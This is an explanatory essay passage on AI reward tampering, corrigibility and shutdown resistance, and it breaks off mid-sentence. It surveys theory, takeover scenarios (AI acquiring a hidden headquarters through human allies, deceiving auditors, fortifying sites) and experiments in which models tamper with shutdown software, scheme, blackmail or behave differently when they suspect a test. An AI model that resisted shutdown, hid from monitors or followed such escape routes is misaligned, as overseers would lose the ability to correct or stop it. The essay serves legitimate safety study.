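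The agent that walks around the user has no incentive to inflate its reward, but still keeps its overseers from correcting it. The agent that ignores future changes would let them correct it, though this result holds only under certain conditions. For instance, the reward program must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the program, the agent might have a reason to change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

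To guard against false information, Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world rather than directly from the camera picture. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens may still know there is no diamond. The reward program would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are spread through a large neural network.

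Everitt and colleagues think that isolating or encrypting the reward process would also give only limited protection, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. They would rather remove the incentive. This is consistent with the work of Cohen and colleagues, who describe what an agent would do if the incentive remained.

### Do trained agents aim at reward at all?

Turner, who also led the work on the power-seeking theorem, thinks agents trained with reward probably don't seek it. He argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, which needn't include any thought about reward.

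Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. The robot is processing information about rubbish when the button is pressed, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later it discovers the button and learns what it does. If the robot cares about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button more often and tidy less.

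On this view, training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without making reward their goal, because it selects equally for anything that reliably goes along with reward, such as tidying. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet most people don't organise their lives around having as many as possible.

Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on what actually happens, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test an agent on imagined situations and correct it much faster. Cohen also thinks that nothing could become far better than people at getting reward across many unfamiliar tasks without trying to get it. In the series of video games, the agent must treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing.

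The video games show that an agent sometimes has to work out what brings a high score. They don't show that it would prefer the score to everything else, since a person can try hard to win a game and still not want to hack the scoreboard. But Cohen also says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. If so, much of the dispute is about the third assumption, which concerns how strongly an agent favours the box hypothesis from the start. Turner expects training to produce agents that are committed to something like the box before they think about the camera, while Cohen expects very capable agents to stay open to both possibilities.

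The kind of agent matters too. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would "always kill you and then wirehead forever", where wireheading is another word for reward tampering. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a separate model of the world for planning. Developers have used such methods on language models, but these models are first trained on a great deal of text about reward. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that the later training could strengthen, a case Turner's essay leaves open.

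So far, the evidence on language models favours Turner. The models often game their tasks, but they rarely seem to pursue the reward itself. Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model on a series of increasingly serious ways to cheat, then gave it access to the code that set its reward. It edited the code in well under 1% of trials. This result is weaker evidence about the agents that worry Cohen, which would wait until they could get away with tampering.

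Even if Turner is right, the button may not be safe. A footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* quotes Quintin Pope, who helped develop its ideas, as saying that the AI "would probably want to establish control over the button". The AI would do this to stop people from using the button to change its values. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking. The robot that loves tidying might lock the button away so that nobody can train it to love something else, just as the agent on the grid walks around the user.

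The overseers would be locked out either way, but Pope's robot has less reason to build a fortress. It doesn't need a working button, so it could smash the button and go back to tidying. It would also stop adding locks once tidying became a better use of its resources.

### Ways out, and what might go wrong with them

Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might prohibit some long-term planning agents. Cohen and colleagues also discuss five technical approaches and their concerns about each.

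In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes people instead of receiving a reward. It works out what they are trying to achieve and helps them. The problem of the box and the camera arises here too, because the recordings of human behaviour reach the agent through a machine. Whatever people do, the machine reliably records human-like actions. An agent that concluded people act in order to produce these recordings would seize the machine to keep them coming. Cohen thinks it may be somewhat easier here to build an agent that dismisses that idea from the start.

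A myopic agent cares only about rewards in the near future. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.99, a 1% yearly risk leaves the agent with a value of 1.98 out of a possible 2, so perfect security would gain it only about a week's reward. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the sake of the next hour. But if the hour ends only when a timer goes off, the agent might break the timer. Cohen has proposed sealing the agent in a room with a human operator and making it care only about reward received before the door opens. It could learn from earlier sessions without caring about later ones. However, it might still manipulate the operator, and its work would be useful only as far as the operator understood it.

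Cohen prefers imitation, in which a system predicts what a person would do and then does it. No person has ever taken over the world, so a good imitator shouldn't either. Some researchers doubt that imitators would be safe, but Cohen isn't convinced by their arguments. The larger difficulty is commercial, because a system that only imitates people won't do much better than they do, and many developers will want more.

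Quantilization aims for more reward than plain imitation by choosing only from the best of what a person might do, such as the top tenth as measured by reward. This becomes a problem when the imitator is uncertain what a person would do. Suppose it gives a bizarre plan a one-in-a-million chance because it can't rule the plan out. A system that picks from the best trillionth can choose that plan every time, because one in a million is a million times larger than one in a trillion. Cohen has worked on an imitator that asks for more demonstrations when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over strange actions.

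The last approach is risk aversion. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that considers many explanations of its past experience and judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible explanation predicts. The agent has never covered the camera before, so at least one explanation will probably predict that doing so ends badly. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it and learns from what happens. It should come to do at least as well as the mentor. How much better it gets depends on how pessimistic its designers make it, and they have to choose without knowing exactly what level of pessimism is safe. If the agent is too pessimistic, it keeps handing the work back to the mentor, and if it isn't pessimistic enough, it may still cover the camera.

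## How could an AI system come to hold a site that people cannot close?

To keep people away from its reward permanently, an agent would need computers that nobody could switch off and a safe place to keep them. Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, who write about risks from advanced AI, have each described how AI systems might end up with such a place. These thought experiments can show whether a chain of events is coherent and where it might fail, but they are not evidence that it will happen.

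### Property in somebody else's name

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes that people have somehow built AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. Each system is about as capable as a person working remotely, so their strength comes from how many there are. Karnofsky supposes that training such a system takes 10^30 calculations and running it takes 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for one year.

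All those copies need servers to run on. If most of the servers are in a few places and the AIs' plan becomes obvious, people can attack those places or turn the servers off. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property they control where they can safely run servers and factories.

His main suggestion is that the AIs could get a headquarters through human allies, whom they might win over with money, lies, threats or a promise of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy buildings in their own names, so the headquarters would officially be human property. From outside it might look like a trading firm with a lot of computers, and the authorities would have little reason to investigate. The AIs could also avoid needing a new building by appearing to do a company's work while using its servers for their own.

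Legal ownership would do more to hide a site than to protect it, because a court can order the owner to let people in and an ally who loses their nerve can call the police. Karnofsky argues that the site would eventually have enough weapons and allies to make outsiders hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Outsiders might also know that the AIs there wanted autonomy and had done some unethical things, but not know how large the threat was.

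For the scenario to happen, a rented building that the police could enter at any time has to become a place that armies avoid, and nobody who knows about it can reveal it in the meantime. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions also have warning signs and still break out quickly once people see a chance of winning.

A government that feared sabotage by a rival country might make this step much easier by building the bunker, the private power station and the guard posts itself, and installing its best AI systems inside. As with the locks on the warehouse server room, whether people could still close the site would depend on who controlled access to it.

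Karnofsky doesn't think running only a few AIs would solve the problem, because the world would still be full of computers for rent. A single AI that escaped its overseers could find a few allies, earn money and rent more servers, and the operation might look like an ordinary group of people running an investment business.

### How a clean record could require a locked door

In a story Christiano published in 2021, automated systems run factories, warehouses, finance and defence. They don't rebel, but their work becomes too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by results. At first, some of those results are false. An automated adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can make the messages coming out of it look good.

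People respond sensibly by penalising any deception they discover later, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. Training now favours systems that avoid anything anyone will ever report as trouble. For years this is nearly the same as avoiding trouble, because running a warehouse honestly is easier than fooling a hundred cameras. But eventually machines also design, build and maintain the cameras, and become able to defeat all of them. The systems then seize the data centres, permanently replace the training data with pictures of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

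A system trained to aim for a clean record has a reason to build barriers against anyone who can repair a camera or reopen an audit, because that person could still produce a bad report. The warehouse agent that shuts out an auditor is an example. Training also penalises whatever misconduct people discover later, so a system that seized only half of the sensors would score worse than one that seized none. Such systems would therefore behave well until they could seize everything.

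Readers asked Christiano why an inspection system wouldn't expose the plan and collect a reward for it. He replied that if people could understand the danger, they would train systems to explain it to them. The scenario therefore works only if the plan doesn't look clearly bad to people even after they have heard all its flaws. By then, the systems trained to look for alarming stories always find one, and people have stopped listening.

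The story depends on this step, and Christiano admits that this step is more pessimistic than what he expects by default. He describes the whole story as one in which society handles AI better than he expects, but aligning AI is harder and the outcome is worse.

He also considers AIs with other goals. A system whose goal covered only the data reaching its own copies could seize just the machines it ran on, without deceiving the whole world. A system with some unrelated goal might have behaved well in training to gain power later. It could leave the sensors alone, as long as people couldn't take back the resources it controlled. Christiano thinks that in these cases things would usually go wrong somewhat earlier, and that there would be more technical ways to prevent this, but adding sensors would help much less.

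### The barrier that nobody planned

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario called the "production web", in which no single actor is to blame. Several companies sell software that can manage a business. Firms that use it make decisions and deals faster, so the others have to adopt it or fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and power start to supply one another, until together they need nothing from outside the group. They also sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong, the firms' facilities are "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs".

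Critch tells the story several times, varying whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks automate or drop out of the new economy. The ending is the same because competitors take over whatever a firm stops doing. If one firm closes its automated factory, for example, another takes its customers. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up.

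The warehouse could become impossible to close in this way. In its first year, the hospital can buy its medicines from three other suppliers. The automated warehouse is cheaper, so two of those suppliers go out of business, and the third sells its lorries. The owner's stop button still works, but pressing it would now leave patients without medicine. The agent may never have considered whether it could be stopped. In one of Critch's versions, governments can't shut down the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

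Physical defences can also arise without anyone intending to keep overseers out. In Critch's fastest version, rival automated organisations divide up the Earth and fortify their territory against one another. Walls built to keep out a competitor's machines would also keep out inspectors.

Christiano doubts that this could happen if each firm's AI really served the firm's owners, because the AI would tell the board where things were heading. A firm that cared about people would also lose little ground to its competitors. Suppose it reinvests 95% of its income while its rivals reinvest 99%, and growth is proportional to reinvestment. After the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, the firm still has about 70% of its original share.

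Critch replies that the boards would give up control themselves. Regular meetings to check what the automated chief executive is doing slow the company down, so the board cancels them, while wishing that every other board would stop cancelling theirs. Christiano would call an AI misaligned in the ordinary sense if it kept its board content while drifting away from what the board wants.

Much of this disagreement is about how heavily oversight would burden companies. A firm can survive spending 4% of its income on oversight, but it might fail if it has to wait three days for a board's approval while its competitors decide in a second.

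### Could one country stop by itself?

For a long period in Christiano's story, people could still shut everything down. Many are frightened, and compare the situation to being on a train going too fast to jump off. But a country that stopped alone would be accepting "military irrelevance", so each country waits for the others.

Suppose two countries face this choice. A country loses 20 if it gives up its automated industry. Unless both countries stop, each loses 50 because of the danger of losing control of AI. A country that is behind the other militarily loses 60, and one that is ahead gains 40. The table shows the result for one country.

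| | The other country stops | The other country continues |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | −20 | −130 |
| It continues | −10 | −50 |

Each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and end up at −50, although both would prefer −20. If a military lead were worth less than 30, each country would be willing to stop if the other did, and they would mainly need a reliable way to check on each other. If it is worth more, an agreement also needs penalties for breaking it.

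Industry is already unevenly spread across countries. Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China accounted for 59% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. A government considering slowing its own automation would certainly notice this imbalance.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) generalizes the argument about unplanned entrenchment. Institutions serve people partly because they need human work and thinking. Soldiers can refuse an order, for example, and workers can go on strike. As AI replaces people in more of these roles, people lose this influence, even if no AI system is hostile and no single technical advance is dramatic.

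The philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. People would notice what was happening and would organise, strike, vote and fight about it, perhaps well before the most capable systems arrived.

This is a good reason to doubt any story in which society slides quietly into disaster. It is a weaker objection to Critch, whose story includes people demanding a shutdown, but only when it would do them too much harm. The timing of the resistance matters a great deal, because hospitals that protest while they still have three other suppliers can switch. Jedlička also doesn't promise that the conflict would end well.

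### Would the AIs work together?

Karnofsky's scenario needs a conspiracy, which he assumes without arguing for it. If 1,000 AI systems know about a secret headquarters and each has an independent 1% chance of telling a human, the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. Overseers could make exposure even more likely by rewarding systems that report others.

But the systems may not decide independently. If all 1,000 are copies of one model, they may well make the same decision, and if they always do, the chance that the secret survives is 99%. For copies that do different jobs and see different information, the chance would be somewhere between that and the figure for independent systems. It helps to use a monitor built from a different model, because it is less likely to share the plotters' reasons for keeping quiet.

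The other two scenarios don't require AIs to conspire. Christiano imagines AIs that compete constantly, like the marketing systems of two burger chains, but all do better if people can't file bad reports. In Critch's story, competition causes the problem. Disagreement among AIs is therefore a strong objection to the headquarters scenario but a weak one to the production web.

### Wouldn't people see it being built?

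*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that if an AI built ordinary robotic infrastructure, people would see it and attack before it was finished. Until then, the AI would depend on a few data centres, which are vulnerable to air strikes, sabotage and power cuts.

This argument is persuasive if the AI has already declared itself an enemy. Otherwise people have to recognise the site as a threat, and companies normally build large data centres with fences, guards and their own generators. In the production web scenario, everyone can see the factories, and most people are pleased with them. Seeing a site gives people a chance to object, but they also need a reason to object and the means to act.

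An almost empty factory running all night would have attracted attention in 1980. This warning sign will probably become less useful as automation spreads. If a thousand such factories exist, an inspector learns very little from seeing another, and somebody has to check who can actually stop the machines inside.

### How long could it manage without people?

The most concrete objection is that AI needs people to keep it running, so an AI that killed everyone would probably stop running too. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI, last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world.

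That is a strong argument against an AI killing everyone soon, but holding a site requires much less. A site with 60,000 GPUs that each last six years needs about 10,000 new ones a year, which it can buy if it trades with the outside world. If overseers cut off its supplies, the site will decline over several years, which may be far too slow for people who need to stop the AI this week. An agent that only wants to finish a month's work doesn't need its own chip factory. Backup power and legal delays could matter more over such short periods, and both depend on how real data centres work.

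In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands, or work for years without expensive repairs. He also thinks a lot of work will be 99% automated but still need a person on site for the last 1%. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential metal, somebody has to be at that mine. Much of the knowledge needed to make chips isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks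 still there.

Cotra expects companies to train AI on this unwritten knowledge, because chip production is a bottleneck and expanding it would be very profitable. More capable systems might also work out what they don't know by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited mainly by their control software, not their bodies, so better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

Automation is spreading. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million. At that rate, the number would double in about eight years. IFR also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, up 24%. Their largest use was in transport and logistics.

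We can learn little from these figures about how well robots could work without people. IFR's definition of an industrial robot covers any reprogrammable machine that handles things and moves along at least three axes, and many such robots are arms bolted to a factory floor. Lee expects such machines to keep working alongside people who bring them parts and repair them.

Humanoid robots are a better test of his view, because they could take over the remaining human jobs without anyone redesigning the workplace. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. If production started at 80,000 a year and doubled every year, it would still take about ten years to reach 100 million a year. Lee says that a rapid rise in numbers would make him expect self-sufficient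 AI sooner, but he would also want to see what the robots can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair, which shipment figures don't show.

The objection that AI needs human labour should therefore weaken gradually, first in warehouses and factories and probably last in chip production. This dependence could stop protecting people long before AI needs nobody. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, far too many to bribe or threaten. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced workers or willing allies might be enough to keep a site running. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how many people it needs over time.

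## Do language models interfere with being switched off when tested?

Some do, and how often depends heavily on what the researchers tell them. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI agents, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. A model ran a short command to get each new problem. Partway through, it saw a notice that running the command again would start a shutdown. A model that accepted this would run the command and be shut down before solving the remaining problems. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

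Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that the models should comply even if the shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4's rate fell to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction".

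So one sentence could make Grok 4 stop almost every time. But the operator has to find the right wording before an emergency, and the sentence that was enough for GPT-5 hardly worked on Grok 4.

Palisade Research's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, describes a test in which a language model had to patrol a room by controlling a robot dog. Pressing a red button in the room would shut the dog down at its next action. When the model saw through the dog's camera that a person had pressed the button, it interfered with the shutdown software in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

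With only ten trials, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the real dog and the simulation may not differ. The button also turned off the dog, so the model could have been protecting the patrol rather than itself.

### A survival drive or an unclear instruction?

Palisade's first results fit three different explanations. Suppose the warehouse owner tells the agent to get every parcel out tonight, and at nine o'clock a message says that the agent's server will be switched off at ten. The agent might keep itself running because it values staying on, only because it can't send out parcels when it is off, or because it misjudged which of the two messages the owner cares about more.

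Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate these two explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which reports a re-test in a modified version of Palisade's maths environment, mainly with the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice. If it looked around first and then complied, that counted as a failure.

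| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trials | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown in advance | 1,000 | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 1,000 | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and how to comply | 1,000 | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 1,000 | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the notice comes after it has finished the task | 1,000 | 100% |

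The team also ran OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini under the last three conditions, with 500 trials each time, and both always complied. If these models had a strong wish to survive, the threat of a wipe should have revealed it. Google DeepMind concludes that the models were trying to do what the user wanted and couldn't tell which instruction took priority. On this view, the danger is harm that neither the user nor the model intends. The team doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

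Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would matter to a company that stops agents thousands of times a day. The third condition both ranked the instructions and explained how to comply, so the results don't show which change had more effect. The team also did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in the team's environment than the team's own instructions did.

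One critic, commenting on the post, thought "ambiguity" was the wrong word for what had happened. In the critic's view, the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but gives more weight to an explicit order. The order stops the behaviour but doesn't change the reasoning behind it. Overseers could write this order because they had anticipated shutdown resistance, but they can't anticipate every harmful act that might help an agent with its work.

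A reply from the team's side distinguished narrow instrumental convergence from general. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model's current job. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its job is. The narrow kind is enough to explain the results, so the test provides no additional evidence for the general kind. The critic answered that the original argument needs only the narrow kind. If every new copy of a model gets a new goal and works out again that a shutdown would get in the way, its overseers face roughly the same risk as from a model with a lasting wish to survive.

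The narrow kind looks manageable if developers can set a model's goal for each session in plain language and add that stopping on request always comes first. The team's side thinks this may well work, and may get easier as models understand instructions better. The critic, however, expects training on longer tasks to strengthen instrumental reasoning until models no longer follow the added instruction.

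Another commenter objected that the plain warning in the second condition was already clear. If somebody asks you to take a maths quiz and to let go of your pen if anyone tries to take it, you don't hide the pen. The researchers instead compare the situation to an escape room where you have just spotted the key to the next door when a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. Many players would assume that the voice is part of the puzzle.

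The model's written reasoning gives some support to the escape room explanation. Without a warning, Gemini failed to comply in about 930 of 1,000 trials, and in 33% of those it suggested that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. With the warning, it failed in about 160 trials and suggested this in 89% of them. Failures with no mention of a puzzle therefore fell from about 620 to about 18. A model can mention a puzzle without acting on the thought, but the plain warning seems to have been clear enough for Gemini to comply in nearly every trial in which it took the shutdown at face value.

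These results are good evidence that the three models don't value survival for its own sake, at least not strongly, but much weaker evidence against Omohundro and Bostrom's argument. An agent that wants to stay on only to finish its task has no reason to resist once the task is done, or once it has been told that stopping takes priority over finishing. The last row of the table shows what we would expect if their argument is right.

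### Prompts that stress the goal

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published further research on a wider set of experiments in which models schemed to avoid shutdown, sometimes through blackmail. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the researchers traced the earlier findings largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. Without this language, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing. The researchers noted that companies almost never use such language in real prompts.

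This fits the crate example, because telling an agent that its goal matters above all else gives it more to lose by being stopped. The finding is only partly reassuring, as such wording isn't unusual. An owner who has just lost a customer might well write that the hospital's order must arrive whatever happens. Emphasising the goal may not be the only cause, since researchers at two Californian universities told Kahn that models protected other AI systems from shutdown without being prompted this way.

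### Interrupting ordinary work

All the tests so far put models in scenes that researchers wrote around a shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupt ordinary work instead. They take a record of an agent working on a task, cut it off at some point, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the operator the model has been told to trust. The check matters because an agent on the internet may well come across a fake order. For example, a rival of the warehouse owner could hide the words "stop all deliveries" in an invoice, and a good agent should ignore them.

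Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, Terminal-Bench 2 of jobs that an agent does by typing commands to a computer, and SWE-chat of recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. There were six kinds of request:

- a direct order to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a failure elsewhere that needs the agent's computing resources
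- a scheduled shutdown
- the cancellation of the task
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes

The researchers inserted each request at ten points in each record and tried it on seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The first three columns of figures in the table show how often each model failed to stop when it could check the signature. The fourth comes from an earlier run on Terminal-Bench 2 without signatures or a trusted operator. For the last column, the researchers hid the emergency halt order in a file or search result, where a model should ignore it.

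| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped for a hidden order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
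| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Every model failed to stop at least once, though the last three in the table did so very rarely. Each figure in the first three columns is based on 3,000 responses, so Fable 5's 0.1% is about three responses.

Without a way to check a request, models tended either to obey hidden orders or to ignore genuine requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for its operator, but it also stopped for most of the hidden orders. Qwen ignored every hidden order, but also almost half of the genuine requests. The signature check cut Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench from 23% to zero, which suggests that much of the apparent resistance in a badly designed test is doubt about who is asking. But DeepSeek's rate on Terminal-Bench was slightly higher with the check than without it.

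Doubt about the request doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of failures came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the request was genuine. These failures made up about 0.8% of all SWE-chat responses.

### Why the agents carried on

A separate AI model sorted the reasons the agents gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, given in 39% of failures, was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these failures came from Qwen, and the agent used the check in few of them. In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the source of the tasks, the agent put the task first. Other agents said they had nearly finished. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had not yet submitted a completed fix.

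Some agents treated an order to stop as a reason to hurry. Told to stop because its budget was running out, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other failures look like slips. In 19% of the failures on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In about half of the failures on SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that even a stated reason may not be the real one.

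The failure rate also varied with the kind of request. When the check was available, cancelling the task produced the fewest failures in all three sources. An agent that works for the sake of the task should behave this way, since finishing a cancelled job achieves nothing. But an order from a human overseer produced almost as few failures on SWE-chat (0.4%, against 0.3% for cancelling the task), and it produced the fewest in the run without signatures. An owner may therefore get a similar result from an order that clearly comes from a person.

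Resistance also changed over the course of the work. On SWE-bench, the overall rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a record to 1.2% near the end, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. A fix is of no use until the agent submits it, so an agent stopped one step before submitting would lose a lot of nearly finished work. On Terminal-Bench, the overall rate peaked around the middle. Qwen's rate fell from 22% in the first part of the record to 3% in the last, mostly because it raised fewer doubts about the request.

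The test measures whether an agent stops when asked, not whether it would build a barrier. The researchers blocked the agent's task commands and recorded how it responded to a single request. They point out that an agent that talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given to the agent in the conversation. An agent that had learned a different goal in training might resist more.

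The failures are also mild compared with those Palisade found. Many conscientious employees would submit a finished fix before stopping. This becomes a problem when the overseer can't wait, for example because the fix is causing the damage.

### What if the model suspects a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, its results may not carry over to real use, and it could appear safer than it is.

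Suppose a model resists 10% of the shutdowns it believes are real and none that it suspects are staged. If it suspects 96% of staged shutdowns, it will resist only 0.4% of them. If it suspects just 20% of real shutdowns are staged, it will resist 8% of them, twenty times the rate its developers expect. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive people and recognise tests may try to appear harmless during evaluation and behave differently afterwards. A more capable model would probably also be better at hiding this.

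The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases the model had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. One of them is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was also included in ShutdownMod.

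But a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it. The AISI figure would be more useful alongside the rate at which the same model considers this during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion couldn't help the model distinguish tests from ordinary work, and its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The example above is alarming because there the two rates differ.

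Evaluation awareness also does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong.

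This may explain part of Palisade's result. When Gemini's reasoning described the shutdown notice as a puzzle to get round, the model had recognised a test but guessed its purpose wrongly. A model that guessed correctly would have complied, possibly only because it was being tested. Evaluation awareness could therefore have raised or lowered the measured rate, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

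More recent models can be sensitive to very small hints that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a coding test with a chance to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if interference fell similarly in a shutdown test, a developer could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the model.

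Anthropic measures how common evaluation awareness is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts, they found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. However, cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed, which is what matters for a shutdown test.

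ShutdownMod was partly an attempt to make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. When these judges saw only the part before the shutdown request, their estimates averaged 0.43 for SWE-chat, 0.92 for SWE-bench and 0.97 for Terminal-Bench. Adding the request and the model's response raised the SWE-chat average to 0.79, so a shutdown request is itself a strong hint. But the same judges also gave about 0.79 to a set of transcripts from real use. The models under test might notice different things from the two judges.

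The SWE-chat results are therefore the best available estimate of how these models would respond at work, and four of the seven models never failed there. But a model that stopped only because it recognised every test would get the same result as one that always stops. Evaluation awareness makes low failure rates harder to trust than high ones, unless there is reason to think a model misunderstood the test.

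### From an ignored request to a catastrophe

Thorstad asks how much any of this supports the fear that people could lose control of AI for good. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out the argument from experiments as a series of three claims, each bolder than the last:

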